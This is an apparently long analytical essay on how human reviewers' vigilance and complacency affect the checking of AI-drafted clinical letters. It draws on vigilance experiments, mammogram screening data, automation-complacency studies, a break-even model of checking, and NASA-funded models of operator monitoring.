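Most vigilance research tests whether people can see or hear a faint difference, but reviewers mainly have to work out what a text means. Studies of tasks that involve meaning or calculation have found results ranging from a steep decline in performance over time to an improvement.

Gyles, Yamani and McCarley designed an experiment to find out why attention declines (*Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*). They asked participants to imagine guarding a computer network. Every 1.5 seconds, four three-digit numbers appeared, representing activity on four servers. Normal activity averaged 490 and malicious activity 510, with a standard deviation of 20 for both. Participants had to press a key if the average of the four numbers suggested an attack, which was present in 20% of trials. The session lasted 12 minutes, and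 the researchers analysed data from 180 people.

Their model assumes that a person is either attending, and compares an imperfect estimate of the average with a cutoff, or has lapsed and is guessing. These are its estimates for the first and last four minutes:

| | First four minutes | Last four minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Trials lost to lapses | 5% | 7% |
| Chance of guessing "attack" during a lapse | 70% | 56% |
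| Typical error in estimating the average | 8.7 | 8.0 |
| Cutoff, relative to 500 | −1.4 | −1.4 |

Lapses became more common, but people who were attending became slightly more accurate, perhaps through practice or because they took in more of the four numbers. The change in lapses and guessing alone would have reduced the hit rate from 77.0% to 75.5%, while better estimates alone would have raised it from 75.9% to 76.9%. The two changes nearly cancelled out, and the hit rate fell by about one percentage point, a difference small enough to be chance.

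In gated review, a lapse would probably do more harm, because a distracted reviewer is likely to approve. If a reviewer catches 77% of faulty drafts while paying attention and approves everything during a lapse, an increase in lapses from 5% to 7% lowers the catch rate from 73% to 72%. This loss is still small, but it occurs after only 12 minutes.

Reviewers may not keep such a stable cutoff with most documents. Gyles and colleagues suggest that the cutoff stayed stable because they had told participants the dividing line was 500, which is easy to remember. A reviewer comparing two doses has an equally clear standard, but one judging whether a letter is too vague does not, so their cutoff could drift.

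Participants also worked much faster than a reviewer would, making 480 judgements in 12 minutes. A reviewer checking 44 drafts an hour would need nearly eleven hours to make as many. Participants could not look back at earlier numbers, and a fifth of the trials contained a signal. Gyles and colleagues note that two earlier experiments with digits and rarer signals found much larger declines. In one, at most 10% of trials were signals, and the hit rate in several versions of the task fell by 10 percentage points or more between the first and second 20 minutes. In the other, at most 2% were signals, and the hit rate fell by about 35 points within 12 minutes. Errors in AI drafts may be that rare, so the small decline in the network task is not reassuring by itself.

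### A million mammograms

Breast screening is closer to gated review than any of these laboratory tasks. A specialist examines cases one after another, taking as long as they like on each, and decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. In *Fatigue and Vigilance in Medical Experts Detecting Breast Cancer*, Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues studied 360 specialists who examined mammograms from more than a million women in England. About 1% of the women had cancer, making it roughly as rare as skips on Mackworth's clock.

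Detection did not decline significantly over 200 cases read without a break, where a break meant at least 20 minutes without entering a decision. Most specialists took more than two hours to read 200 cases. Over those cases, the share of women they recalled fell from 4.66% to 3.24%, almost entirely because they raised fewer false alarms, and their time per case fell from 74 seconds to 55.

Taylor-Phillips and colleagues checked whether the easier cases came later. In part of the data, two specialists had examined the same batch in opposite orders, and both recalled fewer women as they went on. The pattern also held when the researchers compared only sessions of similar length. Their explanation is that specialists raised their cutoff for recalling a woman and searched for less time. Specialists at first recalled so many women with minimal signs of cancer that they could become stricter without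 missing more cancers.

A higher cutoff can sometimes do more harm. In a Norwegian study of 610,104 women, which Taylor-Phillips and colleagues summarise, false alarms fell by 19% over the first 100 cases and detected cancers fell by 5%. The study had no data on cancers that the specialists missed and did not control for the order of cases, so the cause of the fall in detected cancers is uncertain. But something similar may happen to reviewers who already flag few drafts, since any further reluctance to flag would probably make them miss real errors.

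The English specialists could take a break when they felt tired, so the longest sessions may come from people who were coping well. A reviewer who has to clear a queue by noon can't choose when to stop. The specialists were also looking for disease themselves, not checking an answer that a machine had already given.

### Limits on shift length

Taylor-Phillips and colleagues mention regulations that require breaks every 20 to 30 minutes in airport baggage screening and every 10 to 15 minutes in cervical screening. Field evidence for such limits is thin. They found only four studies of vigilance in real work before their own, including the Norwegian one. Of the other three, a brief wartime report on radar operators found a decline after 30 to 45 minutes, but a later study of 16 operators found none. In the third, baggage screeners who could work for up to an hour, with breaks when they wanted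 them, detected as many simulated threats as those who worked for 20 minutes.

A 30-minute limit is reasonable for work that resembles Mackworth's clock, where signals are rare and brief and the person can't set the pace. An example is watching a coding agent's actions scroll past and stopping it if something looks wrong. In gated review, where outputs wait for a decision, time on task alone doesn't justify a 30-minute limit or any other specific limit.

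The evidence also does not show that reviewers can safely work all day, because the mammogram sessions lasted only a few hours and the laboratory tasks were mostly shorter. Limits on night work or very long shifts are better supported by research on sleep loss, although that research measured how people reacted to a counter, not whether they missed errors in a text.

Breaks also have drawbacks. Ten minutes off in every hour would reduce a reviewer's capacity from 44 drafts an hour to 37. The specialists in the English study recalled more women after each break, so compulsory breaks could increase false alarms without catching more cancers. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues recommend letting specialists work without interruption for as long as they choose. A hospital could start with the same policy for AI drafts, if the queue really leaves reviewers free to stop, and shorten sessions if its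 own catch rate falls as they go on.

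## Why people check reliable AI less

Unlike the specialists in the English mammogram study, who had to find the cancers themselves, a physician with an AI draft already has an answer. After a few weeks of sound drafts, checking each one against the patient's record can seem pointless. Psychologists began measuring this effect in the early 1990s, with automation far simpler than a language model.

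### The flight simulation

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people use a PC flight simulation for four 30-minute sessions. Participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The routine missed some, and participants had to catch those themselves.

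Parasuraman and colleagues gave some participants an automated routine that detected a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the share alternated between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine detected far fewer of the malfunctions it missed than people with the changing one did. The researchers concluded that steady reliability had made people complacent.

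The effect disappeared when monitoring was the participants' only task. They detected failures very efficiently, however reliable the automation was. This is one reason to treat complacency separately from the vigilance decrement, which Mackworth found in people whose only task was to watch a clock.

The experiment compared steady reliability with changing reliability, so it doesn't by itself show that people check a more reliable system less. But gated review probably resembles the steady condition. An AI system's error rate may change when the vendor updates it or a new kind of patient starts writing in, but it is unlikely to swing every ten minutes in a way that keeps reviewers alert.

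### A single failure

Good equipment rarely fails, so experiments in which automation repeatedly misses malfunctions don't represent it well. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) therefore studied a single failure in a session. People who were busy with other tasks often missed the failure, particularly when it came late in the session.

In two studies reported in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, Bailey and Scerbo (2007) had participants fly by hand while monitoring several aircraft displays for failures. They also tested whether participants could detect a single automation failure over three sessions. Realistic levels of reliability severely impaired monitoring. Monitoring also got worse as people gained experience with the system, and it was poorest for the displays that took the most thought to check. If the same holds for AI drafts, reviewers will neglect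 the difficult checks most, such as whether a dose suits a patient with failing kidneys.

Participants trusted the more reliable systems more and monitored them less. Trust may not have caused the poor monitoring, since reliability could have produced both. In Bailey (2004), *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity on Monitoring*, a dissertation on two very similar studies, people who reported more trust in automation also monitored worse overall. This correlation slightly strengthens the case that trust causes poor monitoring, but doesn't prove it.

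### Rare errors are easier to miss

A reliable AI system also makes errors harder to find for reviewers who do check, because people tend to miss things that seldom occur. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), a meta-analysis of 29 publications on visual search, reports that making targets rarer can raise the miss rate from 10% to between 30% and 40%. Experience does little to prevent these misses, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence of the effect in radiologists, airport screeners and drivers.

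People miss very rare targets even more often. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014) reports that the detection rate closely followed the logarithm of an item's frequency.

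If reviewers behaved like these players, they would catch 92% of errors when the AI system's error rate was 5%, but only 27% when it was 0.1%. Patients would still be safer with the better system, because reviewers would miss about 7 errors in 10,000 drafts instead of 40.

The players' results depended on how often each kind of item appeared. A physician who regularly corrects wrong dates could therefore overlook an invented allergy if the AI system invents one only once in a thousand drafts. A catch rate averaged over all errors would not show this difference.

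Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. Caruso and colleagues describe a consistent finding that people need stronger evidence before reporting one. Feedback seems to matter. When people are told after each trial whether they were right, they learn from a long run of correct "nothing there" answers to expect nothing. In studies of road hazards and of immature blood cells, the effect appeared only with feedback.

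Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, found the effect without giving participants any feedback. They asked 60 people to look for a letter T among Ls. The T was present in 10% of trials for one group and 50% for the other. After a quarter of the trials, participants reported whether they had been thinking about the search. People missed more targets when their minds had wandered, and in most analyses mind wandering accounted for most of the effect of rarity.

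Physicians in gated review seldom hear about the errors they miss. If feedback is the main reason people check reliable AI less, this should protect physicians somewhat from the decline in checking. However, a physician who compares each dose with the record still gets some feedback, because the comparison usually confirms that the draft was right. If mind wandering is the main cause, not hearing about missed errors offers no protection.

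The effect is also hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven changes that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including slowing responses and adding a second searcher. Only inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and it also produced more false alarms.

### Where the attention goes

Complacent reviewers miss errors for a different reason, which *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* describes as a shift of attention. People with several tasks can't attend fully to all of them, so they give more attention to the tasks that need them and less to the one the automation seems to be handling. How much attention they shift depends on the person, the situation and the automation, which influence each other over time.

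If a physician skips one check during a busy hour and nothing bad happens, skipping the next one feels a little safer. The time saved goes to a patient in the waiting room, who would complain if ignored. The physician may gradually stop checking without ever deciding to.

This would explain why, as Parasuraman and Manzey found, simple practice doesn't overcome complacency. People who practise with a reliable system mostly see it work, which is what draws their attention away. Practice may be more useful if it includes failures. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes earlier studies in which people relied on an aid's diagnoses more readily if they had never seen it fail, for example during training.

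Instructions are less effective. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that instructions can't prevent automation bias, and an experiment by Manzey and colleagues shows how someone can check as instructed and still miss the error.

### The optimal-sampling objection

Moray and Inagaki (2000) objected that experiments like the one from 1993 don't prove that people are complacent. Someone responsible for several instruments can't watch all of them continuously, and should look less often at the ones that rarely go wrong. Someone who does this will sometimes miss a failure just because of bad timing.

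For example, suppose the best plan is to look at a reliable gauge once every five minutes, and each failure shows on it for two minutes. A person who follows this plan will see only 40% of the failures. An experimenter who counts the other 60% as signs of complacency is blaming the participant for following the best plan. In Moray and Inagaki's view, people are complacent only if they look less often than the best plan requires. They called sampling at the best rate "eutactic".

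The objection is weaker when outputs wait for approval, because a faulty draft doesn't disappear while the reviewer is looking elsewhere. But it still applies when reviewers choose how many drafts to check. A reviewer who checks one in five will let through at least 80% of the errors, and whether that is complacent depends on how common the errors are, how much harm they do and how long a check takes.

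### Measuring complacency directly

To tell complacency from sensible sampling, an experimenter has to record what people look at and how often, not just count the failures they miss. The experimenter then has to compare that record with a standard worked out in advance, which reflects how often the system fails, how much effort looking takes, and how much harm a missed failure does. Participants must also have had a chance to learn these things, because otherwise they may be sampling sensibly based on wrong estimates.

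Bagheri and Jamieson (2004), in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, calculated such a standard for a flight simulation with one automated task. Their model assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention. The strategy with the lowest penalty was the same whether the automation was reliable or not. When they applied the model to existing data, people with constant, highly reliable automation used a strategy with a higher penalty, so their monitoring was worse than it needed to be.

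But participants' strategy became more efficient over time, whereas growing complacency should have made it less efficient. Bagheri and Jamieson therefore thought that complacency did not explain the poor monitoring. Their result is a good reason to doubt the usual interpretation of these experiments, but it may not rule out complacency. Participants were also getting better at handling the tasks together, which could have hidden some decline in how well they watched the automation.

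Manzey and colleagues had 56 engineering students supervise the simulated life-support system of a space capsule. When a fault occurred, an automated aid gave 42 of them a diagnosis, while the other 14 had to work it out alone. The readings needed to confirm a diagnosis stayed hidden until a participant clicked on them, which let the researchers record every check. They had also determined beforehand which readings were necessary for each fault.

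The researchers warned the students that the aid was not perfect and told them to check its diagnoses. While the aid was working correctly, the students opened 93.5% of the necessary readings, and this share did not fall over the three 40-minute blocks. They cut back only on readings that were relevant but not strictly needed. They were slightly less thorough when checking took more effort, opening 97.6% of the necessary readings for the simplest faults and 91.1% for the most complex.

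Then the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, and 18 of the 42 followed it. Of the 14 students who had no aid, 13 identified the same fault correctly. Seven of the 18 had skipped part of the check, which looks like complacency. The other 11 had opened every reading needed to tell that the aid was wrong.

Students who noticed the contradiction spent longer on each reading. Those who followed the aid spent no longer than they had when its earlier diagnoses were correct. Some of them may have seen the conflict and trusted the aid anyway, but Manzey and colleagues suggest that some looked at the readings without taking them in. A hospital that logs whether physicians open the patient's record would count all 11 as careful reviewers.

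In earlier studies of this kind, between 21% and 75% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis, and most of the participants who did so had not checked it fully. People can therefore make the same error either by skipping a check or by checking without taking in what they see, and the proportions vary from study to study.

This research doesn't fully answer Moray and Inagaki, because its standard is a complete check of every diagnosis, however much effort that takes. A person might sensibly check less if nobody had asked for a complete check, but the researchers had asked for one, as a hospital does when it requires a physician to approve each letter. Once an organisation has decided that every output needs a proper check, a reviewer who samples a few falls short of that standard, even if sampling is the best plan for the reviewer.

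### When a check stops paying

How far apart those two standards are can be worked out with an illustrative model. Suppose a check costs the reviewer *k* seconds. The draft is wrong with probability *e*, the reviewer catches a share *c* of the errors they check for, and each error that gets through costs them *L* seconds in complaints, corrections and embarrassment. A check is worth the reviewer's time only if

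*e* × *c* × *L* > *k*.

If a check takes 80 seconds, close to the time needed in the earlier example, and catches 80% of wrong drafts, and each wrong draft approved loses an hour, then checking breaks even at an error rate of 80 ÷ (0.8 × 3,600), or 1 in 36. If fewer than 1 draft in 36 is wrong, the reviewer saves time by approving everything unread.

A new reviewer doesn't know the error rate and has to learn it from the drafts. If they start by treating every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior, then after *n* sound drafts in a row they should expect an error rate of

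1/(*n* + 2).

After 34 sound drafts, this is exactly 1 in 36. After 35, it is 1 in 37 and checking is no longer worthwhile. At 80 seconds a draft, the reviewer has spent just under 47 minutes checking by then.

Other starting beliefs and losses give very different results:

| Starting belief about the error rate | Loss per missed error | Checking pays above | Sound drafts before it stops paying | Time spent checking |
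|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every rate equally likely | 10 minutes | 1 in 6 | 5 | 7 minutes |
| Every rate equally likely | 1 hour | 1 in 36 | 35 | 47 minutes |
| Every rate equally likely | 4 hours | 1 in 144 | 143 | 3.2 hours |
| Every rate equally likely | 40 hours | 1 in 1,440 | 1,439 | 32 hours |
| 1 in 10, with the weight of 10 drafts | 1 hour | 1 in 36 | 27 | 36 minutes |
| 1 in 10, with the weight of 100 drafts | 1 hour | 1 in 36 | 261 | 5.8 hours |
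| 1 in 50 | 1 hour | 1 in 36 | 0 | None |

The last row describes a reviewer who believes a vendor's claim that only 2% of drafts are wrong. Checking is never worthwhile for that reviewer, even on the first morning.

Faster checks don't always keep a reviewer checking for longer. With a 40-second check, the break-even rate falls to 1 in 72, so the reviewer checks 71 drafts instead of 35. A reviewer working through a backlog still stops after 47 minutes, because the 71 faster checks take as long as the 35 slower ones. But if only ten drafts arrive each hour, the reviewer keeps checking for about seven hours instead of three and a half.

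The calculation assumes that a draft which passes the check is sound. A more careful reviewer would allow for the fifth of errors they miss. They would then stop checking only after 44 drafts without a detected error, which takes 59 minutes.

Finding an error delays the point at which checking is no longer worthwhile. If one of *n* drafts has an error, the expected error rate is 2/(*n* + 2), which doesn't fall below 1 in 36 until the reviewer has checked 71 drafts. One failure also changes the estimate much more than one success. After 35 sound drafts, another sound one lowers the expected error rate from 2.7% to 2.6%, while a faulty one raises it to 5.3%. Manzey and colleagues likewise found in their second experiment that failures of the aid had stronger effects than reliable operation.

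Some reviewers will stop even though checking would still be worthwhile. If 5% of drafts are wrong, a reviewer should keep going, since that is well above 1 in 36. But a reviewer who notices 80% of errors has a 24% chance of finding none in the first 35 drafts, so about a quarter of such reviewers would give up.

Real reviewers don't do this arithmetic, and many physicians would check a draft for the patient's sake even if no one could trace an error back to them. The model represents such a physician with a larger *L*. It leaves out the drift of attention that Parasuraman and Manzey describe, which happens without any calculation. The model is useful for showing that someone who learns correctly from experience and isn't lazy can still end up approving drafts without reading them.

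### The organisation's loss

The hospital's loss from a missed error can be far greater than the physician's. The hospital may have to treat the harm, compensate the patient and answer to a regulator, and the patient suffers a loss that neither the hospital nor the physician counts. The physician may never hear of the error, because it can take months to surface and many people may have handled the case by then. If the physician has to deal with only one missed error in 20, and spends 20 hours on it, the average loss is one hour per missed error, as in the example.

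Suppose the same error loses the hospital the equivalent of 100 hours. Checking is then worthwhile for the hospital at any error rate above 1 in 3,600. Between that rate and 1 in 36, the hospital benefits from checks that take the physician more time than they save. If 1 draft in 100 is wrong, an 80-second check saves the physician 29 seconds and the hospital the equivalent of 48 minutes, on average.

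A physician who stops checking at that point is sampling well by their own standard but is complacent by the hospital's. Moray and Inagaki's dispute with the complacency researchers is largely about whose losses should set the standard. In gated review, it has to be the organisation's losses, because the organisation introduced the approval step to prevent losses that don't fall on the reviewer.

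Raising the reviewer's own stake is one way to bring the two closer. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that reward makes people less likely to miss rare targets. This suggests that the size of the stake affects how well people look, but the study used a search task, so it doesn't show that rewards would keep physicians opening records.

### Spare time

These calculations hold even when the queue isn't full. If ten drafts arrive each hour, checking them all takes 13 minutes, a utilisation of 22%, which is far below the 70% ceiling from supervisory control. The thirty-fifth sound draft arrives after three and a half hours, so a reviewer who starts at nine could stop checking at about 12:30 on the first day.

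Reviewers with spare time do give up less when they check a draft. If a reviewer with a light load minds losing 80 seconds only as much as a busy one minds losing 20, the break-even rate falls to 1 in 144, and it takes 143 sound drafts to reach it. At ten drafts an hour, that happens on the second working day instead of the first.

Checking is always worthwhile only if the reviewer has no other use for the time. Participants in the 1993 study who had nothing to do except monitor were close to this situation, and they detected failures well. Few hospitals could let a physician do nothing but monitor. A physician with 47 free minutes in the hour has other patients to see or wants to go home on time, and these compete with the patient's record for attention, as steering and fuel management did in the simulation.

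Hiring a second physician to share the drafts would cut each physician's utilisation to 11%. If both still minded losing 80 seconds as much as before, each would reach their thirty-fifth sound draft after seven hours.

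## Tests of models that predict complacency

The break-even calculation shows why a sensible reviewer might stop checking, but its losses and starting beliefs are invented. NASA-funded researchers built models of how people watch automated equipment, used them to predict how people would cope when the equipment failed, and compared the predictions with what people did in simulators.

How useful such a model would be to a hospital depends on how well it does on four tests:

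1. Does it rank conditions correctly? For example, physicians may check less when an AI system drafts whole letters than when it only highlights entries in the patient's record.
2. Does it predict the size of the failure? A hospital might accept physicians missing 10% of faulty drafts but not 60%.
3. Does it predict when complacency sets in? In the break-even examples, checking stopped being worthwhile after anything from 5 to 1,439 sound drafts.
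4. Does it derive complacency from something more basic, or does the analyst enter complacency as a penalty?

Whether a model derives complacency from a mechanism matters most when researchers apply the model to a new job. A penalty estimated from people operating a robotic arm may be quite wrong for physicians, while a mechanism, such as the way people learn from outcomes, is more likely to apply to both.

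Keystroke-level models fail all four tests because their simulated reviewer reads every draft. Microlapse models predict a decline that depends on time on task, regardless of how reliable the AI system is.

### Where people look

Most of the NASA-funded work builds on SEEV, the model that predicts where people look from salience, effort, expectancy and value. Wickens (2021), in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, gives the formula in its simplest form:

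chance of looking at an area = salience − effort + expectancy + value.

*Identifying Black Swans in NextGen* (Wickens, Hooey and colleagues, 2009) explains how to set each term. Salience depends mainly on how strongly an area contrasts with its background. Effort grows with the distance the eyes have to travel. Expectancy reflects how often something changes in the area. Value is the priority of a task multiplied by the area's relevance to it. An analyst can also give the four terms different weights.

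Suppose a display that shows whether a machine is on course scores 1 for salience, 1 for effort, 4 for expectancy and 4 for value. Subtracting effort from the sum of the other three gives a total of 8. If all the other displays together score 12 and people divide their looks in proportion to the scores, this display gets 40% of the looks. Then an autopilot takes over and holds the machine so steady that the display rarely changes. Its expectancy drops to 1 and its total to 5, so it gets 29% of the looks, even though it matters just as much as before.

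The SEEV formula adds its terms, so it predicts that people will keep looking at a valuable display even when expectancy is zero. The break-even calculation multiplies the error rate by the loss, so a reviewer who expects no errors has no reason to look. If an AI system is nearly perfect, SEEV therefore predicts that physicians will still open some records, while the break-even calculation predicts that they will stop.

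SEEV predicts well where people look during normal operation. It accounted for more than 90% of the variation in how pilots of small aircraft divided their looking time, and for 75% in a Boeing 747 simulator.

### What pilots fail to notice

NSEEV extends SEEV to predict whether and when a pilot will notice an unexpected event, such as another aircraft appearing on the runway. The simulated pilot's eyes move around the cockpit about twice a second, following SEEV's predictions, until the event happens. How soon the pilot notices it depends on how salient and expected it is, and on how far it is from where the eyes are then. Many runs of the simulation give a range of noticing times. An event counts as missed if the eyes don't reach it within 7.5 seconds.

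At two looks a second, the pilot has 15 chances to find the event. In a simplified version where each look has the same independent chance of landing on it, a 10% chance per look gives a miss rate of 0.9¹⁵, or 21%. If the pilot looks at the event's location less often, the miss rate rises to 46% at a 5% chance per look and 74% at 2%.

Wickens and colleagues compared NSEEV's predictions with pooled results from 25 studies in realistic flight simulators, in which pilots missed about a third of unexpected events. They chose six conditions, in three pairs. The model correctly predicted the direction of the difference in every pair. All six predicted miss rates were within 14 percentage points of the observed rates, and the correlation between the two was 0.73.

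The pair most relevant to complacency compared the first surprise in an experiment with later ones. When the event was visible through the window, pilots missed 50% of first surprises and 23% of later ones. This 27-point difference was 2.7 times as large as NSEEV predicted, which implies a prediction of about 10 points. Part of the gap may arise because the studies of first surprises more often used a display that draws pilots' eyes down to the instruments. Wickens and colleagues also suggest that a first failure may be a different kind of event from later ones. If so, the model would be least accurate for the first bad draft after a long run of good ones, which is the case a hospital most needs to predict.

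NSEEV also can't predict when complacency sets in, because its simulated pilot learns nothing from uneventful flights. The researchers set expectancy by hand, at 0 for a first surprise and 0.2 for a later one. Wickens and colleagues chose the 7.5-second limit because it fitted an earlier experiment and gave the best correlation with the pooled data, so it too has little independent support.

### The robotic arm

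A more direct test used a simulation of a robotic arm like the one on the International Space Station. Li, Wickens, Sarter and Sebok (2014) had 36 highly trained participants move the arm past obstacles to a target, using three camera views. They compared three degrees of automation:

- The operator steered by hand, using a set of coordinates.
- The operator steered by hand along an orange line that showed the recommended path.
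- An autopilot followed the orange line while the operator watched.

Participants practised for several hours with perfect guidance and then did seven trials. The guidance was correct in the first six. In the seventh, wrong coordinates directed the arm into a table, and the warning that should have sounded near an obstacle failed. Operators without the orange line also received wrong coordinates, so the same error occurred at every degree of automation.

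More automation made routine trials faster and more accurate and reduced workload, but it led to more collisions and near misses when the guidance was wrong. The orange line alone was a good compromise, because it improved routine performance and did little harm when it was wrong.

*Validating a Model of Automation Supporting the Robotic Arm Controller* (Wickens, Sebok and colleagues, 2013) presented an early form of the model, which predicts failures from simulated eye movements. An autopilot moves the arm more smoothly than a person does, so the displays change less, and the operator is less inclined to expect a fault. Both effects lower the model's expectancy term. The simulated operator then looks less often at the display that shows the arm going off course, and notices the error later or not at all.

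*Using Modeling and Simulation to Predict Operator Performance and Automation-Induced Complacency* (Wickens, Sebok and colleagues, 2015) gives the full comparison with the experiment. The correlation between predicted and observed failures across the three conditions was 0.97. *MIDAS-FAST* (Sebok, Wickens and colleagues) presents this correlation as evidence that the model is valid.

However, people did worse than the model predicted. Wickens explains this by saying, "The eyeball is attending. The mindball is not." This fits the 11 students in the experiment by Manzey and colleagues who checked fully and still followed wrong advice. But the model may instead have overestimated how often people looked. To decide between these explanations, researchers would need to check whether the operators who crashed had looked at the right display in time.

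The experiment also provides little evidence of when participants became complacent, because the guidance always failed in the seventh trial and complacency may have developed at any point before it. To find out, researchers would need separate groups whose guidance failed after one trial, after three, and so on.

### S-PRINT

Another NASA-funded tool, S-PRINT, predicts how astronauts on long missions would respond if automation failed and suddenly left them with more work. It extends IMPRINT, the task-network simulation that Rowan used. *Development, Testing, and Validation of a Model-Based Tool to Predict Operator Responses*, by Sebok, Wickens and Sargent, describes the main scenario, in which an astronaut operates the robotic arm while monitoring the system that controls the cabin's air. An automated aid diagnoses faults in the air system and recommends repairs.

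S-PRINT assigns one penalty for a high degree of automation, another for high reliability, and a third if no alert shows that the automation has failed. It adds the three with equal weight, and the total lengthens the time the simulated astronaut takes to deal with the failure. Its developers later added the type of failure, because people may respond differently to wrong advice than to no advice.

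In the validation experiment, the aid worked until the end, when it unexpectedly failed to appear. The researchers compared response times with and without the aid, for both an easy and a demanding arm task. Across these four conditions, predicted and observed times correlated at 0.99 for detecting the fault and 0.88 for completing the repair.

A high correlation is easier to achieve here than it seems, because two of the conditions had an aid and two did not. Suppose people took 50 and 70 seconds with the aid, and 190 and 210 without it. A crude model that predicts 60 seconds with the aid and 120 without it would also have a correlation of 0.99, even though it leaves out the arm task and its predictions are up to 90 seconds too low. Sebok and colleagues add that the validation study gave them an opportunity to improve the model. Unless they fixed every prediction beforehand, part of the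 agreement may come from fitting the model to the data.

S-PRINT would fail the derivation test even if its predictions were perfect. Its simulated astronauts respond more slowly to failures of reliable automation because its developers built in that penalty. The user also specifies whether a failure is unexpected, so the tool can't predict when an astronaut would have stopped expecting one. This is acceptable for a planning tool, since the penalties summarise earlier experiments and let a designer compare options. But a hospital could not use S-PRINT's output as independent evidence that its physicians will become complacent, because the hospital would have entered that assumption itself.

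The failure in the experiment was also easier to notice than an error in a draft. The aid stopped giving advice, which would be like a physician seeing a blank screen where the draft should be. A draft with the wrong dose still looks finished, so the physician may not notice the error.

### Three or four data points

Correlations of 0.97 and 0.99 sound conclusive, but with so few conditions, chance alone can produce very high values. This table compares each result with the correlation needed for significance at the usual 5% level:

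| Test | Conditions | Correlation found | Correlation needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robotic arm, failures | 3 | 0.97 | 0.997 |
| S-PRINT, time to detect | 4 | 0.99 | 0.950 |
| S-PRINT, time to repair | 4 | 0.88 | 0.950 |
| NSEEV, pilots' misses | 6 | 0.73 | 0.811 |

Only the S-PRINT result for detection passes. The robotic-arm study had three conditions, and with so few, unrelated numbers would have a correlation of 0.97 or stronger, in either direction, about 16% of the time. The researchers predicted the direction in advance, which makes a lucky match less likely, and they had good theoretical reasons for it. But the result still supports the model much less than a correlation of 0.97 suggests.

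In another validation, five raters used a related tool to assess three designs for an aircraft's flight management system. The tool's ranking matched what the researchers expected, but a random ranking of three designs would do so one time in six. The validation also compared the ranking with the researchers' expectations rather than with measurements of pilots using the designs.

Correlation also doesn't measure whether the predicted failure rates are too high or too low. If a model predicts that 5%, 10% and 30% of people will crash and the real figures are 10%, 20% and 60%, the correlation is 1, but the model predicted only half the crashes. A hospital that planned for the predicted figures would let through twice as many errors as it expected.

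More data would help, but studying first failures takes many participants because each person can experience only one. If the 36 participants in the robotic-arm study were divided evenly, each condition had 12 people. If six of those 12 crashed, the true crash rate could plausibly be anywhere from 21% to 79%. An experiment of that size can detect a large difference between steering by hand and using an autopilot, but it is too small to test whether a model's predicted failure rate is accurate to within ten percentage points.

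### Models that derive complacency

At least one older model reproduces the basic complacency effect without a penalty. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000) simulates an operator with a network of simple units that learns by changing the strength of its connections. The model explains why people monitor automation better when its reliability varies, as Parasuraman and colleagues found in 1993. It also accounts for the effects of task complexity and of occasionally returning control to the operator.

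This is a better answer to the derivation question than S-PRINT's, because the same learning principles explain several findings. But researchers already knew those findings when they built the model. The instance-based model by Lebiere and colleagues has the same strength and weakness.

Learning models are also the natural candidates for predicting when complacency sets in, because their behaviour changes with each success or failure. An experiment with separate groups, like the one suggested for the robotic arm, could test their predictions.

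### The lumberjack effect

The NASA-funded models share the assumption that the more of the work automation does, the more it helps when it is right and the more harm it does when it fails. Wickens calls this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the higher the tree, the harder it falls.

The height of the tree is the degree of automation, which depends on the stage of the work that the machine takes over, from collecting information, through diagnosis and decision, to action, and on how much the machine does at that stage. A collision-avoidance display that shows all nearby aircraft has a low degree of automation, one that picks out the most dangerous aircraft has a higher degree, and a system that orders the pilot to climb has a higher degree still. By this measure, an AI system that drafts a letter is more automated than one that highlights relevant entries in a patient's record,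 and less automated than one that sends letters without approval.

The main evidence is a meta-analysis by Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey (2014), which pooled 18 studies that varied the degree of automation. With more automation, people performed better in routine conditions and had a lower workload, but they performed worse when the automation failed. They also knew less about what the system was doing (lower situation awareness). Wickens notes that this loss of awareness was statistically significant but weak, and that it may not have caused the poorer response to failures.

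A later experiment, which Wickens summarises, involved 48 people with experience of air traffic control. An automated aid advised them on how to keep aircraft apart. After several sessions of perfect advice, it recommended a manoeuvre that would have brought an aircraft too close to another. Participants handled this first failure much worse than the earlier conflicts. But performance fell much less among the half who had an extra display of the aircraft's altitudes, which let them see what the advice would lead to. Putting the relevant part of the patient's record next to an AI draft might help physicians in the same way.

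### The challenge from nuclear control rooms

Hardly any studies in the meta-analysis used real operators in realistic settings, a drawback that Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues acknowledge in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. Jamieson and Skraaning had tried to fill this gap in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019). Eight licensed crews carried out realistic procedures in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant, by hand and with three degrees of support from a computerised procedure system. Their situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. Jamieson and Skraaning found no effect on workload or on how well crews dealt with failures, and concluded that the lumberjack effect has little to offer designers of complex systems.

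Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test, mainly because the computerised procedure system never failed. The fault was in a valve, and a support system that works well could easily help a crew deal with a broken valve. The experiment is still relevant to plants, where automation often has to handle faulty equipment. But the objection is strong for gated review, because the worry is that the AI's own output will be wrong.

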